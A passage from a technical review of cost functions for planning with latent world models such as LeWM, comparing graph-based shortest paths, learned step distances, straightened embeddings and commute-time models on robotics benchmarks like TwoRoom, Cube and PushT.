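All three planners tried the same 50 problems. The planner using decoded positions solved 31 that the original planner had failed, and failed none that the original had solved. For the planner using estimated frames, those numbers were 37 and one. When Singh allowed only 50 steps instead of 150, the frame-based planner still solved 92% of problems, compared with 20% for the original cost. At 25 steps from the goal, the original cost already worked, and replacing it made little difference.

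The best planner used a cost that measures straight-line distance less well than decoded position does. The third column of the table may explain why it still planned best. For two positions 60 to 80 units apart, the network estimated 45 frames if they were in the same room and 56 if the wall lay between them. The distance between decoded positions ignores the wall, and squared embedding distance is slightly lower across it. This fits the idea that a planning cost should reflect the length of the route rather than the straight-line distance. But the difference between 88% and 98% is five episodes, so the evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence that the original cost was at fault.

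On the weights released by Maes and colleagues, the ranking of the two replacements reversed. Decoded position raised success from 14% to 70%, while the frame-based cost raised it only to 34%. According to Singh, this happened because the network behind the frame-based cost was trained on embeddings of real images, but the planner gives it predicted embeddings. With his own model, the network's average error was almost the same on real embeddings (12.5 frames) as on predicted ones (12.9). With the released model, whose predictions are less accurate, the error rose from 10.4 to 18.0 frames. A linear formula is less likely than a neural network to give wildly wrong answers for unfamiliar inputs.

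The mismatch can't fully explain the 34% result, though, because that result came after Singh had retrained the network on predicted embeddings as well, which reduced its errors to 7.4 and 8.2 frames. The retraining used predictions for recorded actions, but CEM also tries unrecorded actions during planning, and the network may still have been unreliable on their outcomes.

The study covers one simulated environment, TwoRoom, with one training run for each model. It shows that the cost can be the main fault in a latent planner, but not how often it is. TwoRoom also has no objects to grasp and no moves that can't be undone.

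### Replacing the cost with shortest paths

You et al. tested a replacement, the neighbourhood graph cost, on all four LeWM tasks. It needs no training and no knowledge of the true state. They reason that Euclidean distance is reliable between close neighbours, so a long distance should be a sum of many short ones.

Before planning, they build a network of points from the training images:

1. Encode 5,000 random training images, each from a different episode. Their embeddings v₁, v₂, … are the points.
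2. Link two points if each is among the other's 15 nearest points. The length of the link is the Euclidean distance between them.
3. If the network falls into separate pieces, join them by the shortest possible links.
4. Compute the length D_ij of the shortest path between every pair of points i and j.

During planning, each predicted embedding q needs a cost relative to the goal embedding g:

1. If q and g are close enough to lie in each other's neighbourhoods, the cost is simply the Euclidean distance between them. "Close enough" means that g is no farther from q than q's 15th-nearest point, and the same the other way round.
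2. Otherwise, connect q to its four nearest points and g to its four nearest points, and take the shortest of the 16 routes:

C(q, g) = min over i and j of ‖q − v_i‖ + D_ij + ‖v_j − g‖

The horseshoe from the previous section shows the effect. Its far end is 30 steps from the goal and its middle is 15, but the far end looked closer because its straight-line distance is 1.00 and the middle's is 1.93. If links join only neighbouring states, each link is 0.174 long. The path to the goal is then 15 × 0.174 = 2.6 from the middle and 30 × 0.174 = 5.2 from the far end, so the middle is correctly ranked as the better outcome.

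The shortest paths are computed once, and a search with the graph cost takes at most 7% longer. The table gives success rates first with Euclidean distance, then with the graph cost. Each entry covers 300 problems, with three runs of the planner on each.

| Task | 25 steps to the goal | 50 steps | 100 steps (TwoRoom: 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 91.4% → 99.8% | 65.9% → 100% | 27.3% → 94.6% |
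| Reacher | 99.6% → 99.4% | 95.6% → 100% | 80.6% → 100% |
| Cube | 47.6% → 57.9% | 42.7% → 53.1% | 34.8% → 50.6% |
| PushT | 90.6% → 91.2% | 43.3% → 63.1% | 12.8% → 27.9% |

The changes on Reacher and PushT at 25 steps are too small to distinguish from chance, but all the others are clear improvements. These improvements also held for two further training runs and for the released LeWM weights, where success on TwoRoom at 75 steps rose from 28.0% to 95.1%. Singh's learned cost had done poorly with those weights. The two studies used different goals and distances, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the graph cost evidently doesn't need an unusually accurate predictor.

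Most of the gain comes from measuring distance along the graph's paths. The graph cost is also high for any predicted embedding far from all training images, which might help by stopping the search from exploiting nonsensical predictions. To test whether this explains the gains, You et al. kept the connections to the nearest points but replaced the path length D_ij with the straight-line distance between the same two points. Success on TwoRoom at 75 steps was then 41.3%, compared with 94.6% for the full method, and on Cube and PushT the altered version was no better than plain Euclidean distance.

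The method depends on having no false links. If two points on opposite sides of the wall are near each other in embedding space, a link between them becomes a shortcut that the agent can't take. One of the graphs for TwoRoom contained two such links. The planner solved 16% of the problems whose shortest path used them and 96% of the rest. Shortcuts also appeared when You and colleagues used fewer points or more neighbours. With 2,500 points instead of 5,000, success at 75 steps fell from 95.7% to 73.3% on one set of problems, and with 60 neighbours instead of 15 it fell to 45.0%. On the other tasks, these settings mattered much less. A new environment would need its own check, and outside simulation one can't check the links simply by drawing them on a floor plan.

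Tasks with contact remain difficult. With the simulator as predictor, the graph cost solved every TwoRoom problem, but only 74% of Cube problems and 36% of PushT problems at 100 steps. You and colleagues point out that a gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but only the second can lift the cube. If the encoder maps the two images to nearby points, the graph links them and assigns them nearly the same cost. Because the links have no direction, the graph cost, like Euclidean distance, also doesn't account for irreversible moves.

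All the start and goal images came from episodes in LeWM's training data, though You and colleagues left the tested episodes out of the graph. They haven't tested goals outside the range of the recordings, where the nearest points may be a poor guide to the route.

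## Learning how many steps remain

Singh's frame-separation cost and the neighbourhood graph cost both improved planning because they roughly follow the steps-to-goal distance, the number of actions needed to get from one state to another. A network can learn this distance from ordinary recordings without changing the encoder or predictor. Nobody has to label tasks, because a recording already shows how much time separates two frames.

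A better predictor wouldn't supply the distance by itself. Sommer and Schilling (2026) prove in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* that two equally accurate world models can rank the same two goals in opposite orders. For example, if goals A and B differ from the current embedding by (1, 0) and (0, 2), A is closer. Multiplying the first coordinate of every embedding by 10 and adjusting the predictor to match leaves the predictions as good as before, but puts A at distance 10 while B stays at 2. LeWM's SIGReg term prevents this stretching, but it doesn't make distances reflect the number of steps remaining.

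### Regressing the time between two frames

The simplest method, used for Singh's cost, trains a small network m to estimate the time between two frames of the same recording. For frame i and a later frame j, training minimises the squared error (m(z_i, z_j) − (j − i))². The planner then uses C = m(ẑ_H, z_g) as its cost.

The labels measure how many steps the robot took, which may be many more than it needed. Suppose states X and Y are 5 steps apart, but the robot wandered for 40 steps between them in the only recording that contains both, so the label is 40. If a second recording goes straight from X to Y, the estimate that minimizes squared error is the average, (40 + 5)/2 = 22.5. With three 40-step recordings for every direct one, it is 31.25. More recordings in the same proportion bring the learned estimate closer to 31.25, not to 5.

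The bias matters when the robot wandered more on some routes than on others, because the planner only ranks outcomes. Wandering that doubled every distance would not change the ranking. But if a state Z is 20 steps from Y and every recording goes directly from Z to Y, the planner ranks Z above X, even though Z is four times as far from Y.

Such a distance is specific to the behaviour that produced the data, so *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019) alternates between learning distances from the robot's current behaviour and changing that behaviour to shorten them. Under certain assumptions, this process converges to the shortest distances. But each round needs new data, which a fixed set of recordings can't provide.

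Regression also has no label for two frames from different recordings, even when the recordings cross.

### Shortest paths by dynamic programming

The shortest route from a state s to a goal g begins with some action, which leads to a next state s′. The rest of the route must be the shortest one from s′, since otherwise a shorter continuation would shorten the whole. The best first action is therefore the one that leaves the fewest steps:

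d(s, g) = 0 if s is the goal

d(s, g) = 1 + min over actions of d(s′, g) otherwise

This formula joins pieces of different recordings. Suppose one recording goes from A to B to C, and another from D to B to G. One action leads from A to B in the first, and one leads from B to G in the second, so d(A, G) is at most 2, even though neither recording contains both A and G. The formula also corrects the 40-step label if each of the five transitions on the short route occurs somewhere in the data. If one is missing, the network can find the route only by generalising from similar transitions.

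With images, no table can hold all the states, so a network estimates d. Training moves the network's estimate for s toward 1 plus the estimate for s′, which usually comes from a slowly updated copy of the network. This is temporal-difference learning, and Q-learning is the version in which the network also receives an action as input.

Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020) used Q-learning in MBOLD, the system described in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*. The main network outputs Q = γ^d, where d is the number of steps to the goal and γ = 0.8, so that an unreachable goal has the value 0 rather than an infinite distance. A second network proposes the action that minimizes d. A goal five steps away has the value 0.33, one 20 steps away has 0.012, and one 40 steps away has 0.0001, so distant goals are hard to tell apart.

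Sommer and Schilling avoid searching over actions by using only next states that the recordings contain. They approximate the minimum with an asymmetric loss that weights overestimates by 0.97 and underestimates by 0.03. With squared errors and equally common targets of 5 and 40, the best estimate is then 0.97 × 5 + 0.03 × 40 = 6.05, instead of the 22.5 that equal weights would give. Where an action has random results, this loss would make the estimate too optimistic, because it gives the most weight to the luckiest ones.

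### How underestimates spread

The minimum in the formula favors underestimates. Suppose a state has ten possible actions, each of which leaves 10 steps to go, and the network's estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 2. The correct distance for the state is 11, but the smallest of the ten estimates averages 6.9, so the formula gives 7.9 on average. That value then enters the targets for states one step further back, where the minimum again favors underestimates. An overestimate does much less harm, because it has no effect as long as another action has a lower estimate.

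*Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) calls a falsely short distance a "wormhole". Its planner searches for the shortest route through a graph of recorded states, so it will use any wormhole it finds, even though the robot can't make that jump. The false links through the wall in TwoRoom had the same effect. To address this, the paper trains several networks on the same data and combines their distances. Using several networks was crucial on image-based tasks. Averaging their distances worked about as well as taking the largest.

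MBOLD trains two networks and builds its targets from the longer of the two distances they predict. It also adds a loss term that lengthens the predicted distances for randomly chosen actions relative to recorded ones. This term raised the success rate from 41% to 58% on a door-sliding task and made no significant difference elsewhere.

The choice of training goals can also cause underestimates. If every training goal is a frame that the recording later reached, the network gets no examples of goals the robot failed to reach, and it underestimates the distances to them. Random frames from other recordings would be too easy as counterexamples, because the network could usually identify them from the arm's pose alone. For half of each training batch, MBOLD therefore picks goal frames in which the arm's joint angles nearly match those in the current frame. The objects are probably in different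 positions in these frames, so the network has to take them into account to estimate the distance correctly.

### Routes through a third state, and one-way moves

True step counts obey the triangle inequality,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, y) + d(y, g)

for every state y, because the robot can always go to y first and continue from there. Some networks can only produce distances that obey this rule, so whatever they learn about short trips also limits their estimates for long ones. If such a network puts the shelf 3 steps from the table and the table 4 steps from the box, it can't put the shelf more than 7 steps from the box, even if no recording contains that trip. The rule doesn't protect against underestimates, though. One false distance of 1 through a wall puts a low ceiling on the distances between many other pairs of states on either side of it.

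Step counts also depend on direction. Sommer and Schilling give the extreme case, in which one action leads from s to g and nothing leads back, so the distances are 1 and infinity. A distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may differ by direction is called a quasimetric. Their network builds one from two lists of numbers, u and v, that it computes from each embedding:

d(z, g) = ‖u(z) − u(g)‖ + max over j of max(0, v_j(g) − v_j(z))

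The first part is the same in both directions, and the second counts only increases in v. For example, the ball falls from a shelf in one step and needs 12 steps to get back up. If u differs by 1 between shelf and floor, and v is a single number that is 11 higher on the shelf, the distance is exactly right in both directions, at 1 + 0 = 1 down and 1 + 11 = 12 up.

### MBOLD

MBOLD combined a learned shortest-path distance with a video prediction model. The video model predicted 13 steps ahead in 64-by-64-pixel images, and the distance network scored the last predicted image by its distance to the goal image.

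Both networks learned from the same 10,000 simulated episodes of 30 random steps each. Tian and colleagues tested them on reaching with a robot arm, pushing an object in scenes with one or three objects, and moving a sliding door. Each task had 100 goal images, and the results below are averages over five training runs.

| Task | Distance network with planning | Q-learning policy without planning |
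|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 94.4% | 31.8% |
| Push an object, one in the scene | 55.2% | 19.2% |
| Push an object, three in the scene | 44.8% | 15.6% |

The comparison shows that the learned distances were good enough to rank the video model's predicted outcomes, but not to pick single actions without it.

In harder versions of the tasks, the goal image shows the arm far from the object, so the robot has to push the object and then withdraw. An objective that mainly matches the arm fails here, but MBOLD solved 40.2% of these problems with one object. Tian and colleagues report that MBOLD beat earlier objectives for visual planning by at least half on every task. With the same video model and planner, the Q-learned distance also beat frame regression on all the pushing tasks. The robot moved randomly in the recordings, so it took much longer to get from one state to another than it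 needed to. Regression was still competitive on some tasks, helped by a 10-step cap on its labels.

The other baselines included Dreamer, a reward-based world model, and a policy that imitates recorded actions given a later frame as the goal. The imitation policy was among the strongest. Several of these methods normally collect their own data, so the fixed recordings put them at a disadvantage, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge.

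On a real arm, using 1,000 existing recordings, MBOLD opened a drawer in 8 of 10 trials and closed it in 7 of 10. With pixel error as its objective, the same planner opened the drawer in 5 trials and closed it in none. Success depended only on the drawer's final position.

The training goals that drew attention to objects made the arm's own final position less accurate. On simulated pushing problems, the arm ended within 5 cm of its pose in the goal image 64.4% of the time, compared with 83.4% when training left those goals out. In a real test that only required reaching a pose, MBOLD stopped 14 cm away on average, and the planner with pixel error 6.6 cm. The lost accuracy is worth accepting for pushing, where the arm's final position doesn't matter. But it means that the sampling of training pairs partly determines which parts of the goal image the robot tries to match.

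### Frame counts on a fixed LeWM

In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found, as Singh did, that plain frame regression can be enough for TwoRoom. They froze LeWM and trained the network on 100,000 pairs of frames. They then tested it on 100 long-distance problems, half of them across the wall, with a limit of 50 actions. They also tried PLDM, the older latent world model, and a control network trained on shuffled labels.

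| Planning cost | LeWM | PLDM |
|---|---|---|
| Squared embedding distance | 7.0% | 32.7% |
| Learned frame count | 96.7% | 84.0% |
| Same network, shuffled labels | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The LeWM result comes from networks trained without the episodes used to make the test problems. The shuffled control shows that not just any learned cost would have helped.

The bias did so little damage because the TwoRoom recordings come from a program that steers to the doorway and then to its target, with some noise, so the time taken is usually close to the time needed. Li and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.88 between frame separation and the true route length. For pairs 76 to 100 frames apart, it was only 0.20, partly because a narrow range lowers any correlation. Frame separation would be a much poorer label in random recordings like MBOLD's.

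The choice of training pairs also mattered. On a related set of problems, pairs from across whole episodes gave 97.5% success, compared with 36.7% for pairs at most 50 frames apart. A network trained only on short separations has no basis for ranking distant outcomes. In another test, which used true route lengths as labels, success fell from 100% to zero when the researchers left out all states near the doorway. A network trained on one layout also solved no problems when they rotated the wall.

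Li and colleagues traced the original failure to a few directions in the embedding. The two that encode the agent's position made up less than 1% of the squared distance between predicted outcomes and goals. Planning with only those two solved 90.8% of problems on the related set, while planning with all the others solved 1.7%.

The PushT results show that a cost can rank plans well without raising success much. Li and colleagues trained the network for this task on the true difference in position and angle, a stronger signal than time. With goals 50 steps away, this cost ranked candidate plans almost perfectly by their real outcomes (rank correlation 0.96, against 0.49 for embedding distance), but success was only 42.0%, compared with 40.0% for embedding distance. Adding the two costs gave 52.7%. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to contact, prediction errors, the search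 and poor recovery from mistakes. They didn't test frame counts on PushT, so it's unclear how well time labels work for pushing.

### Learned shortest paths on LeWM and PLDM

Sommer and Schilling trained their quasimetric network on recorded embeddings while keeping both world models frozen. The network learns from each step in the data and from goals taken from the same recording or from others. The table lists success rates for CEM, first with squared embedding distance and then with the learned distance.

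| Task | LeWM | PLDM |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 25 steps | 84.0% → 100.0% | 93.3% → 100.0% |
| TwoRoom, 100 steps | 13.3% → 73.0% | 52.0% → 49.3% |
| Cube, 25 steps | 74.0% → 80.0% | 62.7% → 75.3% |
| Cube, 100 steps | 58.0% → 77.7% | 58.7% → 69.3% |
| Reacher, within 0.1 radians | 98.7% → 88.0% | 96.7% → 75.3% |
| Reacher, within 0.05 radians | 80.3% → 63.3% | 80.0% → 56.3% |

The Cube gains are larger than they look, because an arm that does nothing already passes 56.0% of the 25-step problems and 45.3% of the 100-step ones.

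On Reacher, the learned distance made CEM clearly worse. Reacher has no walls to go around, and embedding distance already ranked outcomes well there, so the learned distance had little to add and could introduce errors. With MPPI and gradient descent, switching to the learned distance changed success rates by less than 6 percentage points and sometimes raised them. CEM may have been better than the other two methods at finding outcomes whose distance the network underestimates, though Sommer and Schilling didn't test this.

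Their main system, RP1, replaces CEM with a network trained to improve a plan step by step against the learned distance. It needs 9 predicted outcomes per decision, while CEM uses 9,000. With LeWM, it solved 99.3% of TwoRoom and 85.3% of Cube problems at 100 steps, and 95.3% of Reacher problems at the stricter tolerance. So the learned distance was usable on Reacher with a different search. RP1's training uses only recordings, but Sommer and Schilling chose the final version of its networks with 43,200 simulated episodes for each combination of task, distance and world model, which would be hard to do on a real robot.

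Even an accurate distance cannot correct a wrong prediction. In failed Cube episodes, LeWM predicted that the cube would attach to the arm after a missed grasp. That outcome would be close to the goal, so its low cost is correct. Sommer and Schilling retrained the world models on the planner's episodes, including its failures, and then retrained the planner. Success at 25 steps rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWM and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM.

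### Learning from order, or from what persists

A cost doesn't have to count steps to rank outcomes. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, use only the order of frames in successful runs. If the robot reached the goal, a later frame should usually have a lower cost than an earlier one. For a margin m, the loss is

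max(0, m + C(later, goal) − C(earlier, goal))

With a margin of 1, a cost of 5 for the earlier frame and a cost of 6 for the later one, the loss is 2. It falls to 0 once the later frame's cost is 4 or less. A 40-step detour no longer inflates a label, but frames within the detour may still be in the wrong order. The researchers therefore remove loops in which the agent returns to a place it has already visited.

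The loss trains a small adapter, which transforms both embeddings before the planner compares them, while the encoder and world model stay fixed. To obtain successful runs, the planner starts close to the goal, where the original distance works. The starting positions then move outwards in bands as the adapter improves. Failed runs also help, because frames close to successful routes count as better than frames far from them.

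On DotWall, a two-room task like TwoRoom, success rose from 27 to 49 of 50 problems, and on a U-shaped maze from 41 to 48. In layouts with the wall and door moved, the DotWall adapter put the position with the shorter route first in 85.8% of pairs, up from 71.9%, though Mylonas and Spyropoulos didn't run the planner in those layouts. Besides recordings, the method needs practice runs by the agent, 6,121 for DotWall alone, and a signal when the agent has reached the goal. The bands would also need many more starting positions in a scene with several objects.

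*Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (Jang and Ryoo, 2026) obtains a distance for planning without distance labels. It fits a single matrix A that predicts LeWM's next embedding from the current one, without using the action. SIGReg gives every direction of the embedding a variance of about 1, so if A carries over a fraction λ of a direction's value, the unpredictable remainder has a variance of 1 − λ². That variance is 0.04 for λ = 0.98 and 0.91 for λ = 0.3. The planner measures Euclidean distance in only the most predictable directions. A further restriction on A ensures that the same directions stay the most predictable over any number of steps.

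With goals 50 steps away, success rose from 60.0% to 96.7% on TwoRoom and from 42.0% to 96.7% on a U-shaped maze. Success on a larger maze rose by 15.3 percentage points. In these tests the planner predicted all 50 steps, so it could find a complete route through the door, and the cost function was only needed to identify a good endpoint.

The gains didn't extend to the other tasks. PushT needed all 192 directions, and on Reacher and Cube the chosen directions did no better than random ones. Choosing directions by predictability is risky because it can leave out information the task needs. On Cube, the 32 most predictable directions contain the cube's horizontal position almost perfectly, but nothing about its height or whether the gripper is open, so a planner that used only those directions couldn't distinguish a lifted cube from one on the table.

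Jang and Ryoo also trained a quasimetric network on the same frozen model, using the number of steps between frames. Averaged over six tasks, the network beat their projection by 0.9 percentage points in the standard tests and 1.7 in the longer ones. On these tasks, removing noise from the embedding helped nearly as much as learning step counts. However, the projection depends on SIGReg, and it gave no improvement on a TwoRoom model trained without any such term.

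Both cost functions are symmetric, so neither can represent a move that the robot can't undo. *Temporal-Distance JEPA* and other methods go further and retrain the encoder.

### What a perfect distance would still miss

If a network gave the exact number of steps from any state to the one in the goal image, walls, detours and one-way moves would no longer mislead the planner. But the count would still include steps needed to match details of the image that the person doesn't care about.

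Suppose a robot is asked to put a fork to the right of a plate, and the goal image happens to show its arm folded away. One plan puts the fork in place but leaves the arm 12 steps from its folded pose, so the plan's distance to the goal is 12. Another leaves the fork on the rim of the plate, where the robot could move it into place and fold the arm in 8 steps. The planner chooses the second plan because its distance is shorter, although only the first has done the task.

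An exact distance can be less useful than a crude one. If someone has taken away the mug that appears in the goal image, no sequence of actions leads to that state. Every outcome is then infinitely far from the goal, so the planner can't use the cost to rank them. Embedding distance would still be lower when the fork is in the right place.

With step counts, a nearly finished task also scores almost as well as a finished one. A lid that is one push from closed has a distance of 1, but if the robot has to seal a box of soup before carrying it, that lid is as much a failure as an open one. Suppose one plan closes the lid but leaves the arm 3 steps from its pose in the goal image, and another stops one push short with the arm in the right pose. Their distances are 3 and 1, so the planner chooses the second plan, even though the box will leak.

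If the robot has time left, replanning would often fix this, since the last push still lowers the distance from 1 to 0. A learned distance might not fall with that push, though. The network of Li and colleagues was typically off by about 13 steps on pairs it hadn't trained on. Its errors are probably smaller for nearby states, but here a single step separates success from failure. Multiplying the whole cost by 100 wouldn't help, because the two plans would stay in the same order.

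## Training embeddings for planning and using subgoals

The neighbourhood graph cost and the learned costs keep the encoder and change how the planner measures distance between embeddings. Another remedy is to retrain the encoder so that plain Euclidean distance follows the number of steps. The planner can also keep both the encoder and the distance but aim at subgoals, which are nearer targets on the way to the goal image.

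### Straightening the path

Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, penalise bends in the path that the embedding follows during a recording. If v_t = z_t+1 − z_t is the change in the embedding over one step, their training loss is

‖ẑ_t+1 − z_t+1‖² + λ × (1 − cos(v_t, v_t+1))

The added term, weighted by λ, is 0 when two successive changes point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

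Straightening a path slightly can correct the planner's ranking of points along it, as the horseshoe example shows. Each step there turns the path by 10°, for a penalty of 0.015, so the 30 steps bend it through 300°. The middle of the path lies 1.93 from the goal and the far end only 1.00, so the planner wrongly ranks the far end as closer. If training halves the turn to 5° without changing the length of the steps, the path bends through 150°. The distances become 2.44 and 3.86, and the planner ranks the two points correctly, although the penalty has fallen by only 0.011.

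The loss doesn't need step counts, so a detour in a recording can't inflate a label. Wang and colleagues found that learned distances in a maze matched the lengths of the shortest routes, even though the recorded agent hadn't taken those routes.

The table shows success rates without and with straightening. The encoder is DINOv2 with a small trainable network on top, and the agent carries out one 25-step plan without replanning.

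| Task | Gradient descent | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 80.0% → 90.7% | 92.0% → 100% |
| U-shaped maze | 44.0% → 94.0% | 75.3% → 94.0% |
| Medium maze | 72.0% → 82.7% | 92.7% → 86.7% |
| PushT | 70.0% → 77.3% | 71.3% → 80.0% |

Straightening improved planning by gradient descent on every task. Wang and colleagues prove, for a linear predictor, that straighter paths make the cost more evenly steep in all directions, which helps gradient descent converge. Straightening also improved CEM on three tasks, but lowered its success rate by six points on the medium maze. With goals 50 steps away and replanning after each step of the model, straightening raised gradient descent's success rate from 72% to 88% on the medium maze but left it at about 25% on PushT.

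*Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) added the penalty to LeWM. This improved planning more clearly on Cube and TwoRoom than on PushT, where ordinary training already straightens the paths.

### Labels from elapsed time

*Temporal-Distance JEPA* trains LeWM's encoder and predictor together with a learned directed distance, the kind Sommer and Schilling used on frozen models. The distance is trained to equal the number of frames between two frames of the same recording and to exceed a minimum for frames from different recordings. The predictor is also trained to stay accurate over five of its own predictions in a row, the number the planner uses. After training, the planner can use the learned distance or the Euclidean distance between the retrained embeddings.

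*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RC-aux, which trains a network to estimate whether one state can be reached from another within h steps. For two frames 12 steps apart, the label is "no" at h = 10 and "yes" at h = 15. Without such "no" labels, the network could learn to recognise frames from the same recording and ignore h. RC-aux also trains the predictor on its own outputs. During planning, it can lower the cost of a plan that passes through a state from which the goal seems reachable in the remaining steps.

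*Temporal-Distance JEPA* compares the two methods with LeWM on the same problems and with the same search limits.

| Task | LeWM | RC-aux | Temporal-Distance JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 97.4% | 98.6% | 100.0% (learned distance) |
| Reacher | 96.0% | 96.8% | 97.0% (learned distance) |
| PushT | 83.6% | 81.4% | 86.0% (Euclidean) |
| Cube | 68.0% | 81.6% | 82.2% (Euclidean) |

Only the gains on Cube are large. Each figure averages ten runs of the planner on one trained model, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The small lead on Reacher also depends on scoring the whole predicted path. When the planner scored only the last state, Temporal-Distance JEPA solved 74% and LeWM 86%.

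With the same trained model on PushT, planning with Euclidean distance solved 86.0% of problems and planning with the learned distance solved 69.0%, although the learned distance followed elapsed time more closely (rank correlation 0.91 against 0.79). Nearly all failures with the learned distance came after the pusher had touched the block, when success depends on small corrections to position and angle. Using the learned distance far from the block and Euclidean distance near it solved only 77.6% of problems.

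*Predictive but Not Plannable* separates the parts of RC-aux's training. All four models below plan with plain Euclidean distance.

| Additional training | TwoRoom | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| More of the ordinary training | 84.8% | 52.8% |
| Multi-step prediction | 86.4% | 69.6% |
| Reachability labels | 92.4% | 60.0% |
| Both | 93.2% | 74.8% |

On Wall, training on longer predictions helped more than the reachability labels, so not all of the gain came from better distances. On Reacher, the retrained model had a success rate of 81.2% when planning with Euclidean distance, no better than LeWM after more of its ordinary training (82.8%). Success rose to 87.2% only when the planner also used the reachability estimate.

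### Embeddings shaped by a value function

*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder with the dynamic programming described in the previous section. It also uses an asymmetric loss like Sommer and Schilling's, but multiplies the distance from the next state by a factor γ slightly below 1.

The discount factor γ compresses long distances, because a goal n steps away gets the distance (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, the distance is 18.5 for a goal 50 steps away and 19.9 for one 100 steps away. Destrade and colleagues give this as one reason their method is weak at long range, and another is that training rarely samples any particular pair of distant states.

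| Encoder training | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Unfamiliar mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and a spreading term | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Value, Euclidean distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Value, directed distance | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| Value, directed distance, and prediction | 61% | 85% | 43% |

The directed distance did best even on Wall, where every move is reversible. Also training the encoder for prediction lowered scores by 10 to 20 points. Adding a term that spreads out the embeddings lowered scores too, to 49%, 75% and 39% for the Euclidean version.

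### Commute time and equal spread

Hauri, Buttaroni and colleagues explain why a spreading term can distort distances in *Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning* (2026). They aim to preserve the commute time, which is the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from one state to another and back.

Suppose three states lie in a row, A–B–C. A random walk starting at A reaches B in 1 step. Returning from B to A takes 3 steps on average, because half the time the walk goes to C first. The commute time between A and B is therefore 4, and between A and C it is 8. Embeddings whose squared distances are 4, 4 and 8 form a right-angled triangle, with C farther from A than B is.

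If training forces the three embeddings to spread equally in both directions of the plane, they form an equilateral triangle, and A is as far from its neighbour B as from C. For a planner starting at A with C as its goal, moving to B would not reduce the distance to the goal.

The general formula is

commute time(s, s′) = V × Σ over k of (u_k(s) − u_k(s′))² / λ_k

V is a constant for the environment. The u_k are patterns of values over the states (eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian), and λ_k is small if pattern k changes little between neighbours. In the example, the slow pattern varies from A to C with λ = 1, and the fast one separates B from A and C with λ = 3. Correct distances therefore need three times as much variance along the slow pattern as along the fast one, but LeWM's SIGReg term pushes every direction toward the same variance.

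Hauri and colleagues train their model, CTWM, to predict the change Δ in the embedding rather than the next embedding. If T is the predicted change and Σ the covariance matrix of the embeddings, the loss is

‖Δ − T‖² + β‖T‖² − α log det Σ

The middle term keeps successive embeddings close together. The last term prevents collapse by rewarding a large overall volume, but lets the spread differ between directions. Hauri and colleagues prove that the best encoder then makes squared distances proportional to commute times, up to the number of patterns that fit in the embedding. The proof assumes deterministic, reversible moves and a fully trained predictor.

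Commute time still differs from the number of steps to the goal. It is the same in both directions, and it falls when more routes connect the two states. In a ring of four states, the commute time is 6 between neighbours and 8 between opposite states, although opposite states are twice as many steps apart. The order is still correct, which is what the planner needs.

The table gives success rates with LeWM and then CTWM, averaged over three training runs. The agent had 50 steps for the nearer goals and 125 for the farther ones.

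| Task | 25 steps to the goal | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 88.8% → 100% | 17.3% → 98.3% |
| Pointmaze | 68.5% → 100% | 28.2% → 98.8% |
| Reacher | 83.3% → 82.3% | 81.0% → 98.2% |
| Cube | 64.8% → 89.8% | 61.7% → 73.0% |
| Scene (drawer, window, buttons, cube) | 69.3% → 82.3% | 40.3% → 57.5% |
| PushT | 91.5% → 92.2% | 15.3% → 26.5% |

Random actions solve 45% of the Cube problems. CTWM also differs from LeWM in other ways, such as using an embedding of 64 numbers instead of 192, so these results reflect the combined effect of all these differences. Better evidence for the volume term comes from a small artificial environment with known commute times. CTWM's squared distances fitted those times with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for a version that also predicted changes but forced equal spread.

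### Supervising what decides success

An encoder can also fail by representing the quantities that decide success too imprecisely. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, tested LeWM on stacking cubes, where the hand must end within 2 cm of its goal position. A linear formula recovered the hand's position from the embedding with a typical error of 3.2 cm. Three large pretrained encoders also missed the 2 cm tolerance.

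To fix this, they add a linear readout during training that predicts the success quantities from both the encoder's and the predictor's output, and they add its error to the loss. They discard the readout after training, so the planner still compares embeddings with a goal image. With supervision of the hand, the readout error fell to 0.14 cm.

The success rate rose by 5.1 percentage points on stacking (from 30.1%), 3.4 on Cube (from 68.5%) and 3.5 on PushT (from 91.5%), over 2,000 problems per task. On a fourth task, which involved inserting a coffee pod, supervising only the pod's position added 3.9 points, while supervising pod and hand together made no significant difference. Each result comes from one training run. Across five stacking models trained with supervision on both quantities, but with different weights and training runs, the gain ranged from 1.4 to 11.4 points.

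Leaving a quantity out of the supervision can lower success on problems that depend on it. On stacking, supervising only the hand raised success by 5.9 points on problems where only the hand had to move, but lowered it by 8.2 points where the cube had to move too. Supervising only the cube had the opposite effect. Readout precision doesn't explain this, because the model trained on the cube alone also encoded the hand more accurately than the original LeWM, yet it reached fewer hand positions.

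This method requires people to decide what matters before training, whereas part of the appeal of planning is that they can choose the goal afterwards. This restriction matters little if later goals are also positions of hands and objects, which cover many requests. But a model tuned to a cube's position may not keep information about its colour or angle. The training data must also contain the true values, which on a real robot requires tracking the objects. Hara and Suzuki do not say what to supervise when success is a relation such as contact or a firm grasp.

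### Planning through nearer targets

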